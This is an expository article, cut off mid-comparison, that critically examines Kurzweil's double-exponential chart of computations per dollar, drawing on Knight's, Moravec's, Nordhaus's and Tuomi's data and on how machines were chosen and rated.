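# Kurzweil's claim that computations per dollar grew as a smooth double exponential across five computing technologies

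## What computations per dollar and double-exponential growth mean

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the computing speed a fixed sum of money buys rose along a single curve throughout the twentieth century, and that the rate of growth was itself growing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, on a chart where ordinary exponential growth forms a straight line, and his points curved upward. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this pattern double exponential growth and extends the curve far into the twenty-first century to forecast computers' future abilities. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who updated the chart in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), on steve.blog,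 calls it "the most important graph ever conceived". His version shows an improvement by a factor of about 10^19, or ten billion billion.

Kurzweil's chart covers more than Moore's law, though people often confuse the two. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. Kurzweil measures the computations per dollar that a whole machine provides, rather than the number of components on one kind of device, so his measure also applies to machines without transistors.

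### The five technologies

Kurzweil calls a basic computing technology a "paradigm". In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002) he named five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The machine counts and years in the table below come from the list in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where the chart of 49 machines appeared before the 2001 essay. The last column gives the dates that the economist William Nordhaus assigned to the machines in his larger collection in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007).

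| Technology | How it works | Example | Kurzweil's list | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical and electromechanical calculators | Wheels and counters, later with electric drive | Herman Hollerith's tabulator, 1890 US census | 5 machines, 1900–1928 | Mechanical c. 1623–1945; electromechanical 1902–1950 |
| Relays | Switches that an electromagnet opens and closes | Konrad Zuse's third computer, 1941 | 3 machines, 1939–1941 | 1939–1944 |
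| Vacuum tubes | Electronic switches in glass tubes, with no moving parts | UNIVAC I, 1951 | 11 machines, 1943–1955 | 1942–1961 |
| Discrete transistors | Solid switches, wired together one by one | PDP-8, 1965 | 12 machines, 1958–1966 | 1956–1979 |
| Integrated circuits | Many transistors on one chip | IBM PC, 1981 | 18 machines, 1968–1998 | Microprocessors, 1971 onward |

The labels in the table are not fully settled. The 1999 book calls the first group "mechanical" and uses "electromechanical" for the relay machines. The technologies also overlapped. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum-tube machines continue for five years after the first transistor machine, so a change of technology on the chart spans several years.

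The machines also did very different jobs. Hollerith's tabulator counted the people in a given category, but it could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test of 1889, it processed 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours, or about one card every two seconds. Plotting that machine and a personal computer on the same vertical axis requires a decision about what counts as a computation.

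### Measuring speed per $1,000

The quantity on the axis is price-performance, computing speed divided by cost:

price-performance = operations per second × 1,000 ÷ price in constant dollars

For example, the Digital Equipment Corporation introduced a small computer called the PDP-8 in 1965. A computer architecture textbook's section *Historical Perspective and Further Reading* lists its speed as 330,000 additions per second and its price as $16,000. In 1965 dollars, that is 330,000 ÷ 16 = 20,625 additions per second per $1,000. By the textbook's price index, $16,000 in 1965 equals $75,390 in 2003 dollars, so a chart in 2003 dollars would place the PDP-8 at 330,000 ÷ 75.39, or about 4,380 additions per second per $1,000.

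Adjusting for inflation changes the shape of the curve, but the choice of base year, whether 2003 or another, only moves every point up or down by the same factor. In the same textbook table, price-performance rises 1.9 billion-fold between the UNIVAC I of 1951 and a Pentium 4 computer of 2003 without the adjustment, and 11.5 billion-fold with it. Over 52 years, that means a doubling every 1.69 years without the adjustment and every 1.56 years with it.

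Choosing how to count operations is harder. Nordhaus used the time for an addition for machines up to about 1944, because nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War did nothing but add. For later computers he used instructions per second and formulas that also include memory and the size of the numbers a machine handles, and for recent ones he used suites of test programs. He then linked these measures into one index, in which a person working by hand scores 1. That person needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The links are imprecise for early machines, where published estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three.

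A second machine from the textbook's table shows how much the result depends on how computations are counted. IBM's System/360 Model 50 came out in 1964, a year before the PDP-8. It performed 500,000 additions per second and cost $1 million, or about 104 additions per second per $1,000 in 2003 dollars. The PDP-8 performed 42 times as many additions per second per dollar. But the PDP-8 added 12-bit numbers and the IBM machine 32-bit numbers. Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999) defines performance as operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 16. The IBM machine also had sixteen times the memory, and its price included input and output equipment. Neither ratio is exactly wrong, but they measure different things, so anyone drawing a chart has to choose one.

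Cost raises a similar difficulty. An analyst who has only a rental price must convert it into a purchase price, or convert purchase prices into a cost per hour. Nordhaus calculated a cost per hour by charging each machine 10 percent interest and 10 percent depreciation a year, assuming 2,000 hours of use, and adding estimates of running costs. Counting only interest and depreciation, a PDP-8 at $75,390 costs about $15,080 a year, or $7.54 an hour. It can perform 1.19 billion additions in that hour, or roughly 158 million per dollar. This is literally "computations per dollar", whereas Kurzweil's measure is speed per $1,000 of equipment. The two measures change at the same rate only if useful lifetimes, hours of use and running costs stay in a steady proportion to the purchase price. Nordhaus judged running costs to be a substantial share of the total for many computers.

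### Exponential, double exponential, superexponential

Write P(t) for price-performance after t years and P₀ for its starting value. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time T:

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms turns this into log₁₀ P(t) = log₁₀ P₀ + 0.301 × t/T, the equation of a straight line. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor (each mark on Jurvetson's chart is worth 100 times the one below). Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and faster doubling as a steeper one. On an ordinary axis, the same data look nearly flat for most of the period and then rise steeply. Jurvetson warns against reading anything into the apparent turning point, because adding another decade of data moves it.

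In the caption *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist who drew a similar chart, put the gain from 1900 to 1940 at a thousandfold and the gain from 1940 to 1980 at a millionfold. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings and a millionfold gain is about twenty, so the doubling time fell from four years in the first period to two in the second. On a logarithmic chart, the curve rises twice as far in the second forty years as in the first.

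In double exponential growth the logarithm itself contains an exponential term:

log₁₀ P(t) = a + b × e^(ct)

Here a, b and c are constants, and b and c are positive. The slope of the curve on a logarithmic chart is bc × e^(ct), which grows exponentially. The doubling time at any moment is 0.301 divided by that slope, so it shrinks by the same percentage every year. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small-arms technology, uses the same form, written as exp[θ₁ + exp(θ₂ + θ₃t)], and credits it to Kurzweil. Kurzweil points out that this kind of growth is very fast but finite at every date.

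His three doubling times do fit the definition. Put three years at 1930, the middle of his first period, and one year at 2001. A double exponential through those two values has a doubling time that halves every 45 years, and for 1958, the middle of his second period, it gives 1.9 years. He reported two. This is a mild test, since two of the three numbers went into setting the constants, but the numbers are at least consistent with one another. (Kurzweil also published a fitted formula of this type.)

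One of Kurzweil's favorite illustrations is weaker evidence for double-exponential growth. He writes that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, while by 2001 the industry was adding another million every day. Plain exponential growth produces the same kind of contrast, because each doubling adds as much as the total already reached. Double-exponential growth differs only in that its doubling time falls.

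Double-exponential growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose doubling time falls. *Discovering a Regularity* lists two other kinds, in which the logarithm rises with the square or the cube of time. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec described a doubling every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. This growth sped up overall, but it was not a true double exponential because its doubling time stayed the same for the first three decades.

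These forms are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye. From 1900 to 2000, a parabola with three free constants can stay within a factor of two of the double exponential that matches Kurzweil's doubling times. Points that scatter by a factor of ten are too noisy to show which curve is right. The data on such a chart therefore cannot support a name as exact as "double exponential", and "superexponential" is safer.

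The choice matters more when the curve is extended. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), puts the doubling time on Kurzweil's curve at 0.93 years as of 2023. It forecasts a tenfold gain by 2030 if growth is exponential at the slower pace found in recent studies, and closer to a thousandfold if Kurzweil's curve holds. The second number looks too high. Seven years at 0.93 years per doubling give a factor of about 180, and the slow shortening of the doubling time raises that to perhaps 250. The post describes its figures as rough, and the gap between 10 and 250 is still wide enough to show that the choice matters.

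### A curve or a break

A trend break can also produce an upward bend. If price-performance grew exponentially at one steady rate and then at a higher steady rate, a logarithmic chart would show two straight lines meeting at a corner. The corner would be easy to see with measurements for every year, but with only a few scattered points on either side, a smooth curve looks just as natural.

Two ordinary exponentials joined end to end can closely match the same double exponential. If the first doubles every 2.9 years from 1900 until about 1959, and the second continues from there, doubling every 1.4 years, the pair stays within a factor of about 2.2 of the curve. Published estimates for a single early machine can differ by more than that.

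The early data are sparse as well as rough. Kurzweil lists five machines from before 1939, only one of them from between 1919 and 1939. Nordhaus gathered information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the performance and price figures reasonably reliable for only 12. He interprets the record as showing a break in the trend around 1944.

If the double-exponential curve is right, growth should keep accelerating and the doubling time should keep shrinking. If growth instead sped up at a break, that break may have had a particular cause, such as the arrival of electronics during the war, and it doesn't imply that another will follow. Choosing between the two descriptions requires a statistical test that penalizes each for the number of constants it uses, because a more flexible shape will always fit the points more closely.

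### Three claims in one

Kurzweil's statement makes three claims that can be true or false separately: the growth rate rose over the century, the machines lie close to one curve, and the shift from one technology to the next left no visible jump, so that the trend held, as he put it in 1999, "regardless of the type of hardware used".

A break in the trend to faster growth would fit the claim of acceleration but contradict the claim of a single smooth curve. A steady exponential could fit every point through every change of hardware without any acceleration. The growth rate could also have risen mainly because each new technology brought a sudden leap, in which case the smoothness would come from the curve drawn through the data.

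The absence of jumps is surprising because Kurzweil's own account of progress implies some unevenness. He holds that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens as the method nears its limits, until a new technology takes over. A chain of S-curves should produce ripples, and he points them out on two other charts in the same essay. On the computing chart, then, "no visible jump" can only mean that any ripples are smaller than the ordinary scatter among machines of the same period.

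That scatter is larger than it looks. The gap between a machine and the fitted curve is its residual, which can be converted into years of progress by multiplying the number of doublings in the gap by the doubling time. A tenfold residual is 3.32 doublings, which equals a little over three years of progress if the doubling time is one year, about 6.6 years if it is two, and about ten if it is three. On a chart that spans 19 powers of ten, a tenfold gap takes up about a twentieth of the height, so most readers would say that the point sits on the line.

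Kurzweil makes the same conversion but concludes that even large errors barely change a forecast that looks decades ahead, noting that a factor of 100 equals only about six years of progress at the 2001 growth rate. He is right about such forecasts, but large errors do matter when testing whether computations per dollar jumped as relays gave way to tubes, or tubes to transistors. The PDP-8 and the System/360 Model 50 went on sale a year apart and differ by a factor of 42 in additions per dollar. At a two-year doubling time, that is nearly eleven years of progress, more than the eight years spanned by all the transistor machines on Kurzweil's list.

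## 1966 to 1998: the first long data series, by Knight and Moravec

More than thirty years before Kurzweil published his chart, Kenneth Knight, a business professor at Stanford, measured how much computing a dollar bought. His study, published in the magazine *Datamation* in 1966, covered 225 computers, from the Harvard Mark I of 1944 to machines delivered in 1963. It left out the tabulators and desk calculators at the start of Kurzweil's chart, but it included far more machines from the period it covered. Kurzweil's list has only 23 vacuum-tube and transistor machines from 1943 to 1966.

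### How Knight rated a computer

Knight wanted to know how fast each machine did useful work, so he first measured what that work consisted of. He analyzed about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems run on two IBM models, and nine commercial programs, including payroll and inventory control. Arithmetic was a small part of the load. In the scientific mix, multiplication and division made up 8% of operations, while logic, branching and other manipulation made up 72%.

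From this mix Knight calculated how long each processor needed for a million operations. He added the time it stood idle waiting for input and output, and adjusted the result for memory:

computing power = memory factor × 10^12 ÷ (computing time + waiting time)

Both times are in microseconds per million operations, and the result is in operations per second. The memory factor is 1 for a machine with 32,000 words of 36 bits. It rises roughly with the square root of memory in scientific work and with the cube root in commercial work, so sixteen times the memory makes a machine about four times as powerful for scientific work. Knight found no way to measure the effect of memory, so he relied on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other specialists.

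Knight's ratings broadly agree with other people's. *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, compares four rating methods, including Knight's, on the machines they share. The ratings from each pair of methods form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes. This supports Knight's ranking of the machines, but two methods still disagree about how fast performance grew if the slope of their line isn't one.

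Knight's cost figures are weaker. He expressed cost as the seconds of machine time that a dollar would rent, and The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) points out that he never explained where he got these numbers. The Harvard Mark I, the Harvard Mark II and the government's SEAC all have the same value, 50.94 seconds per dollar. All three were one-off machines with no market rent, so the figure looks like a rough estimate.

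### How fast Knight's computers improved

Knight reported that operations per dollar rose by an average of 81 percent a year for scientific work and 87 percent for commercial work between 1950 and 1962, which implies doubling times of about 1.2 and 1.1 years. Kurzweil puts the doubling time of price-performance at two years over nearly the same period, falling to one year only by 2001. If Knight's averages are right, most of that acceleration did not occur.

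Knight's averages are probably too high. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) describes how he fitted a single model to all the years together. His equations give each period its own line relating a machine's power to its cost, and the lines are parallel. For scientific machines at the same rent, his published coefficients put the 1962 line about 124 times higher than the line for 1950–1952. Over eleven years, that is 55 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.6 years. The commercial coefficients give 54 percent. Knight did not show how he calculated his averages.

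The condition "at the same rent" matters because Knight's data supported Grosch's law, a rule of thumb from the 1940s that computing power rises with the square of cost. A customer who paid twice the rent got about four times the power. A customer who kept the same budget and moved to a faster machine therefore gained more from technical progress than one who kept the same speed and paid less. The customer who kept the same speed got only about 26 percent more machine time per dollar each year, by Knight's coefficients for scientific computing. A chart of computations per dollar mixes these two kinds of gain whenever its typical machine changes size.

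The Shape of Code tried to reproduce Knight's regression from his published data. It came close for commercial work, where computing power rose as cost raised to the power 2.38, compared with Knight's 2.18. For scientific work the exponent was 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92, and the post doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may arise because Knight dropped machines that fell well below the fitted line for their year before making his final fit. His rates therefore describe the better machines of each year. The refit also found that machine time per dollar, at a given speed, rose by 15 percent a year from 1953 to 1961. The last two rows of the table convert this figure to growth at a fixed rent, using the refit's own exponents.

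| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's stated average, scientific | 1950–1962 | 81% | 1.2 years |
| Knight's stated average, commercial | 1950–1962 | 87% | 1.1 years |
| Knight's coefficients compounded, scientific | 1951–1962 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Knight's coefficients compounded, commercial | 1951–1962 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| The Shape of Code's refit, scientific | 1953–1961 | 64% | 1.4 years |
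| The Shape of Code's refit, commercial | 1953–1961 | 39% | 2.1 years |

All six estimates come from one collection of machines, but their doubling times range from 1.1 to 2.1 years. The choice of method can therefore change the doubling time by nearly a factor of two, almost as much as the fall Kurzweil claims, from two years in the 1950s to one year in 2001.

Growth was also uneven within the period. By Knight's scientific coefficients, computing power at a given rent doubled about every two years from the early 1950s to 1959, and then every year until 1962. Knight attributed a surge in commercial computing in 1953–1954 to magnetic tape, but he found no simple explanation for the other swings. He later published data on 63 more machines, from 1963 to 1967. The Shape of Code found that the yearly gain in that set "jumps around a lot". In the double exponential that fits Kurzweil's doubling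 times, the doubling time shrinks by only about 1.5 percent a year. Swings this large would hide such a slow change in any record of ten or fifteen years.

The biggest step in Knight's table comes before 1950, so his growth rates don't include it. Multiplying his scientific speeds by his costs gives about 2 operations per dollar for the electromechanical Harvard Mark I of 1944, about 237 for ENIAC, the vacuum-tube machine of 1946, and about 6 for a relay computer that Bell Laboratories completed in late 1947. This change of technology, at least, did bring a jump. ENIAC performed about 40 times as many operations per dollar as the newer relay machine, which equals about 16 years of progress at the three-year doubling time that Kurzweil gives for 1910 to 1950. The costs of these machines are guesswork, but most of the difference comes from speed, since ENIAC was 110 times as fast as the Bell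 machine.

### How Moravec rated older and newer machines

Hans Moravec's series starts in 1900, so it covers the years before and after that change. He built it to predict when computers would match the human brain. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) that he began in 1974 with a chart of transistor costs, which had fallen a hundredfold per decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. That is an ordinary exponential trend, with costs halving every 1.5 years. *Mind Children* (1988) plotted the cost of computing instead, and by 1998 his chart included 150 machines.

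Many later studies use this collection. Kurzweil's source notes, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, include Moravec's machine list, and much of the data in Nordhaus's first study came from *Mind Children*, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Any agreement among these charts about the early decades is therefore partly a result of shared data.

Moravec measured power as the amount of information a machine produces per second. That first Nordhaus study, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), gives the formula:

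power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The top line is the number of bits each operation yields. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. One example is a machine with 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory that adds in one microsecond and multiplies in five. Each operation yields about 47 bits and takes 1.5 microseconds on average, so the machine produces about 32 million bits per second. At 50 bits per standard instruction, that is 0.63 million instructions per second (MIPS). Nordhaus rates the same machine at 1 MIPS, so the conversion to MIPS is also approximate.

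Moravec's formula doesn't require a stored program, so it can rate a desk calculator on the same scale as a computer if the calculator's addition time, multiplication time, word length and memory are known. But the formula doesn't count a computer's ability to select its own next step, so it probably overrates the pre-war machines. Memory also counts for far less than in Knight's formula. Sixteen times as much memory adds only four bits, or about 8 percent, to the example above. Nordhaus checked the data for 10 of the 18 machines from before 1943.

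Moravec rated recent computers by their scores on standard test programs. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS depends heavily on the choice of test and the design of the processor. Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a common notation. He converted scores from several test suites, counting one point on the 1992 SPEC test as 1 MIPS and one point on the 1995 version as 40, and said that the results were usually within a factor of two of each other. He then divided each machine's power by its cost to get MIPS per $1,000.

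### Did Moravec find a curve or a change of pace?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measures progress slightly differently before and after 1940. He gives a thousandfold gain in calculation speed over hand methods from 1900 to 1940, which is a doubling every four years, and a millionfold gain in computation at a given cost from 1940 to 1980, which is a doubling every two. But machines were already faster than clerks early in the century. Nordhaus cites a 1909 report in which the manufacturer Burroughs put its calculator at about six times a clerk's speed. If the machines of 1900 were that fast and reached 1,000 times hand speed by 1940, they improved only about 170-fold, doubling every 5.4 years. The pace would then have changed more sharply around the war than Moravec's round numbers suggest.

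He described the acceleration in two ways. In the text, he wrote that the pace "quickened with the appearance of electronic computers during the war", which suggests a break in the trend rather than the continuous curve implied by his chart's caption, where he interpreted the upward bend as "an accelerating rate of innovation".

Moravec's numbers fit either description. A double exponential whose doubling time halves every 40 years matches both of his forty-year gains exactly. On that curve the doubling time is 2.9 years in 1940, 1.4 years in 1980 and about 1.1 years in 1997, which is close to the 18 months he reported for the 1980s and the 12 months he reported for the late 1990s. A single wartime break fits less well because it can't account for the faster growth after 1980.

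The two descriptions differ most for the years between 1940 and 1980. On the smooth curve, the doubling time halves over that period, while Moravec wrote that capacity doubled every two years after the war and that this rate became the industry's standard. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it, and those that fell behind lost business. He explained the speed-up of the 1980s separately. Microcomputers reached consumers, competition increased, and engineers began designing computers on cheap workstations, which helped cut the time to bring out a new generation from two years to less than nine months. His history therefore has two periods of acceleration, each with its own explanation. But the workstations fit Kurzweil's idea that each advance helps produce the next.

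The evidence for the second speed-up is weaker than it looks on the chart. Moravec credits the data for 1987 to 1994 to a computer architecture class at New York University. He also noticed that the points scatter less in the 1990s, probably because competition was driving weak machines off the market faster. If so, a line through the middle of the points would steepen even if the best machines had kept improving at the old rate. Knight had limited this problem by leaving out machines that lagged behind.

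Sandberg tried to fit a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to Moravec's data. The hyperbola did not fit, and he concluded that the growth was "just superexponential". He gave no statistics and did not compare a smooth curve with a broken line.

Moravec nevertheless used the acceleration in his forecasts. In the 1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. After adding the data from the 1990s, he expected a $1,000 computer to perform 100 trillion by about 2030, a hundred times as much computing per dollar at nearly the same date.

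## 2002 to 2005: disputes over the machines chosen and how they were measured

Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated decades ahead from the record of past machines. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi argued that even the much better documented record of computer chips did not follow the simple trends people saw in it. His paper deals with chips and computers from the 1950s onward, so it does not cover Kurzweil's tabulators and relays. But several of his objections apply to any chart of this kind, and Kurzweil's 1999 list of 49 machines is detailed enough to check them.

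### Tuomi's case against the chip trends

Tuomi describes how people extended Moore's prediction about the number of components on a chip to the chip's processing power, then to a whole computer's power, and finally to the price of computing. Each supposedly improved twofold every 18 months, an interval Moore said he never proposed. Transistor counts can't establish these claims, because processing power depends on what the transistors do, a computer also needs memory and software, and prices depend on the market.

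Even Moore's own evidence was weak. In 1965 he predicted chips with 65,000 components by 1975, and in 1975 he reported that the industry was roughly on course. His example was a memory device that held 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel stopped making the device after a few months.

For later years, Tuomi plotted nearly every Intel processor instead of one from each generation. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then jumped, mainly because of cache, memory that holds data the processor needs quickly. Intel had included some cache on its processor chips since the 486, and it now added the cache that had been on separate chips. In 1998 that change alone took the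 Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months.

His conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" is too strong. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 2.04 years, which is almost exactly the rate Moore proposed in 1975. The 18-month version does fail badly, since it predicts about 1.5 billion transistors for 2000.

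Dates are also a problem. Manufacturers first offered 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi notes that sales volumes would justify placing them in 1983. Most charts don't indicate which date they use. At a two-year doubling time, a seven-year shift corresponds to a factor of 11.

Tuomi's evidence on prices bears most directly on Kurzweil's chart, because both concern computing per dollar. Economists had long tried to adjust computer prices for quality. One method, the hedonic price model, estimates how much buyers pay for extra speed or memory and uses those values to compare machines from different years. The table gives some of the results Tuomi collected, with halving times calculated from the annual falls in price.

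| Machines | Period | Fall in quality-adjusted price per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | 1953–1972 | 27% | 2.2 years |
| Computer processors | 1972–1984 | 19% | 3.3 years |
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 3.5 years |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 1.7 years |
| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 1.3 years |
| Personal computers, another estimate | 1995–2000 | 17% | 3.7 years |

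Tuomi concluded that by about 1990 the evidence supported price declines of 20 to 30 percent a year, which he converted to halving times of 45 and 32 months. That conversion is wrong, because those are the doubling times for computing per dollar that grows by 20 or 30 percent a year. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. Both are still longer than 18 months, so his point holds, but by a smaller margin.

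The desktop figures show prices falling faster and faster, which partly supports Kurzweil. The earlier figures don't support him, because the decline slowed between the first two rows of the table. The results for the late 1990s depend heavily on the method, and some models show prices rising.

These numbers also measure something different from Kurzweil's. A hedonic index values extra speed at what buyers pay for it. If a computer that is twice as fast costs 50 percent more, the index treats it as 1.5 times as good, while Kurzweil's measure counts the full doubling in speed. A slower fall in quality-adjusted prices therefore doesn't refute his chart.

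The hardest objection to answer is that computing power has no agreed unit. Computer makers set up a standard suite of test programs in 1989 and revised it in 1992, 1995 and 2001, partly because some companies had tuned their software to the tests. They deliberately made successive versions incompatible. Tuomi concluded that no well-defined data could show computing power growing exponentially.

The objection goes too far for the century as a whole, because price-performance on Kurzweil's list rises about 23 trillion-fold, and no plausible disagreement about units could produce such a rise. The objection is stronger over a single decade. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, and doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold, so ratings that differ by a factor of three can't distinguish the two.

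### Kurzweil's answers

Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* announced that Kurzweil would debate Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton at a Stanford conference in September 2003. Kurzweil answered doubts about Moore's law in print by saying that his argument doesn't depend on it. In 2001, he had called speed per unit cost a better measure than transistor counts because it also reflects advances in design, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before finishing the previous one.

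Kurzweil's list rates every machine by the time it takes for one addition, and "calculations per second" is the reciprocal of that time. The list captures advances such as pipelining and parallel processing only in part, because they raise a machine's rating only if they shorten the listed addition time.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also addresses the suggestion that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a schedule that chip companies set for themselves and then meet. He replies that similar trends exist in fields where nobody had noticed a trend to keep up with. Tuomi also rejects the self-fulfilling prophecy, but he credits unusual economic conditions in which the supply of chips set the pace more than customers' needs did. He therefore allows that progress could slow when those conditions change, while Kurzweil expects each advance to bring the next one sooner.

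The 2005 book reports that Intel's transistor counts doubled every two years, which matches Tuomi's endpoints. Kurzweil and Tuomi disagree about processor speed. Kurzweil reports that MIPS ratings doubled every 1.8 years, while Tuomi found a doubling time of slightly more than three years for most of the period from 1971 to 1995. Part of the gap probably arises because Tuomi included budget and low-power versions of each processor, and a line through only the fastest chips would be steeper.

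Kurzweil gets close to a one-year doubling time by combining cheaper transistors with faster switching. He calculates that the cost of one transistor switching once halves every 1.1 years. But this measures how often transistors can switch, and a processor doesn't turn every switch into useful work.

Kurzweil also gives an example from his own life. In 1967 he used an IBM 7094 that ran at a quarter of a MIPS, and in 2004 he had a $2,000 computer that ran at 2,000 MIPS and cost about a thousandth as much. He counts 24 doublings in 37 years, but his numbers give a factor of 8 million, which is 23 doublings, or one every 19 months. A double exponential through his stated doubling times would give 29 or 30 doublings over the same years, almost a hundred times as much progress. He suggests that counting the newer computer's larger memory and better software would shorten the doubling time. That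 may be right, but his chart doesn't adjust for either.

The chart hardly changed. The 2005 version again has 49 machines, and the book prints the same fitted formula as the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's description of the bend did change. In 1999 he called the fitted curve close to a straight line, with a slight upward turn. By 2001 he was writing that he "didn't get a straight line" and had found another exponential curve instead. In 2005 he considered the gentle acceleration beyond doubt.

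### Which machines made the list

Kurzweil describes the 49 machines only as "notable" or "famous", and they are spread very unevenly across the five technologies. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of price-performance within each technology gives the doubling times below. The last column shows the results after one change to the data.

| Technology | Machines | Years from first to last | Doubling time | Doubling time after one change |
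|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 5 | 28 | 4.0 years | 5.7 without Babbage's Analytical Engine |
| Relays | 3 | 2 | 0.8 years | 1.3 without Zuse's third computer |
| Vacuum tubes | 11 | 12 | 7.0 years | 2.8 without Colossus |
| Discrete transistors | 12 | 8 | 1.0 year | 1.4 without the two machines of 1958 |
| Integrated circuits | 18 | 30 | 1.6 years | 1.5 with a higher rating for the 1993 Pentium |

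Only the last group yields a stable estimate of the doubling time. The other estimates depend so much on single machines that they can't show whether the doubling time shrank steadily from one technology to the next.

The first point on Kurzweil's chart is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never finished. Kurzweil placed it at 1900 because he judged that mechanical technology could have supported it by then. Nobody built the machine, so its date, speed and million-dollar cost are all estimates.

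The first two machines classed as transistor machines, the Datamatic 1000 and the Univac II, relied mainly on vacuum tubes. Moving them to the tube group gives 13 tube machines and 10 transistor machines, and the first transistor machine then dates from 1959.

The relay group is too small to show whether the change of technology was smooth, and 11 years separate the last mechanical machine from the first relay computer. Price-performance rose about 12-fold across that gap, as a three-year doubling time predicts, but a sudden leap followed by years of stagnation would produce the same endpoints. The switch from relays to tubes looks much less smooth. Colossus, dated 1943, has 115 times the price-performance of Zuse's third computer of 1941, and ENIAC, dated 1946, has 17 times. A three-year doubling time predicts factors of only 1.6 and 3.2.

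A proper test would compare old and new technologies in the same years. Knight's figures make this possible for ENIAC and the 1947 Bell relay computer. Kurzweil's list doesn't allow that comparison because it has no relay machine after 1941.

All eight machines on the list from 1939 through 1949 were special projects, several of them wartime ones, rather than standard commercial products. The price of such a project includes the full design cost, whereas a manufacturer spreads that cost over every copy it sells. Price-performance can therefore rise when the list moves to commercial computers with the UNIVAC I in 1951, even if the underlying technology doesn't improve.

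Colossus makes later progress with vacuum tubes look slow because it comes first among Kurzweil's tube machines and has such a high rating. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used it against the Lorenz cipher, which protected German teleprinter messages. Kurzweil lists it at 5,000 calculations per second, the same as ENIAC. Colossus read punched tape at 5,000 characters per second, so the rating seems to treat reading and testing a character as an addition. Rating it as a general calculator is generous, because it was a specialized machine for logical tests and counting.

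In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil mistakenly wrote that Turing's relay-based "Robinson" machine broke the Enigma code. Histories of Bletchley Park link the Robinson, a forerunner of Colossus, to the Lorenz cipher. Turing helped design the bombes to attack Enigma. The mistake does not affect the data, because neither the Robinson nor the bombe is among the 49 machines. The relay group consists of two Zuse computers and one from Bell Laboratories.

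Choosing famous machines also changes what kind of computer the chart follows. From 1982 onward, all nine entries are personal computers. Before the 1970s nearly all the electronic machines were large systems, with a few minicomputers among them. Three comparisons from the list show how much this shift matters:

- From the PDP-8 of 1965 to the Apple II of 1977, both small machines, price-performance doubled every 3.1 years.
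- From the PDP-10 of 1968 to the VAX of 1979, both larger systems, it doubled every 4.6 years.
- From the PDP-10 to the Apple II, it doubled every 1.3 years.

The last rate is much faster because it combines technical progress with a move to a cheaper class of machine. Buyers did benefit from that move, but a chart of all machines sold, weighted by how many people bought each one, would show it happening gradually as customers switched. In a list of famous machines, the change appears wherever the compiler stops including the older type.

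### Ratings and prices

Even after choosing a machine, an analyst can place it at very different heights on the chart. The UNIVAC I is a good example because its design and price are well documented. Kurzweil's list gives it an addition time of 120 microseconds, or 8,333 additions per second, and a price of $930,000. The textbook table that supplied the earlier PDP-8 figures gives 1,900 additions per second and $1 million. In dollars of the time, the two ratings are:

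8,333 ÷ 930 = 8.96 additions per second per $1,000

1,900 ÷ 1,000 = 1.90 additions per second per $1,000

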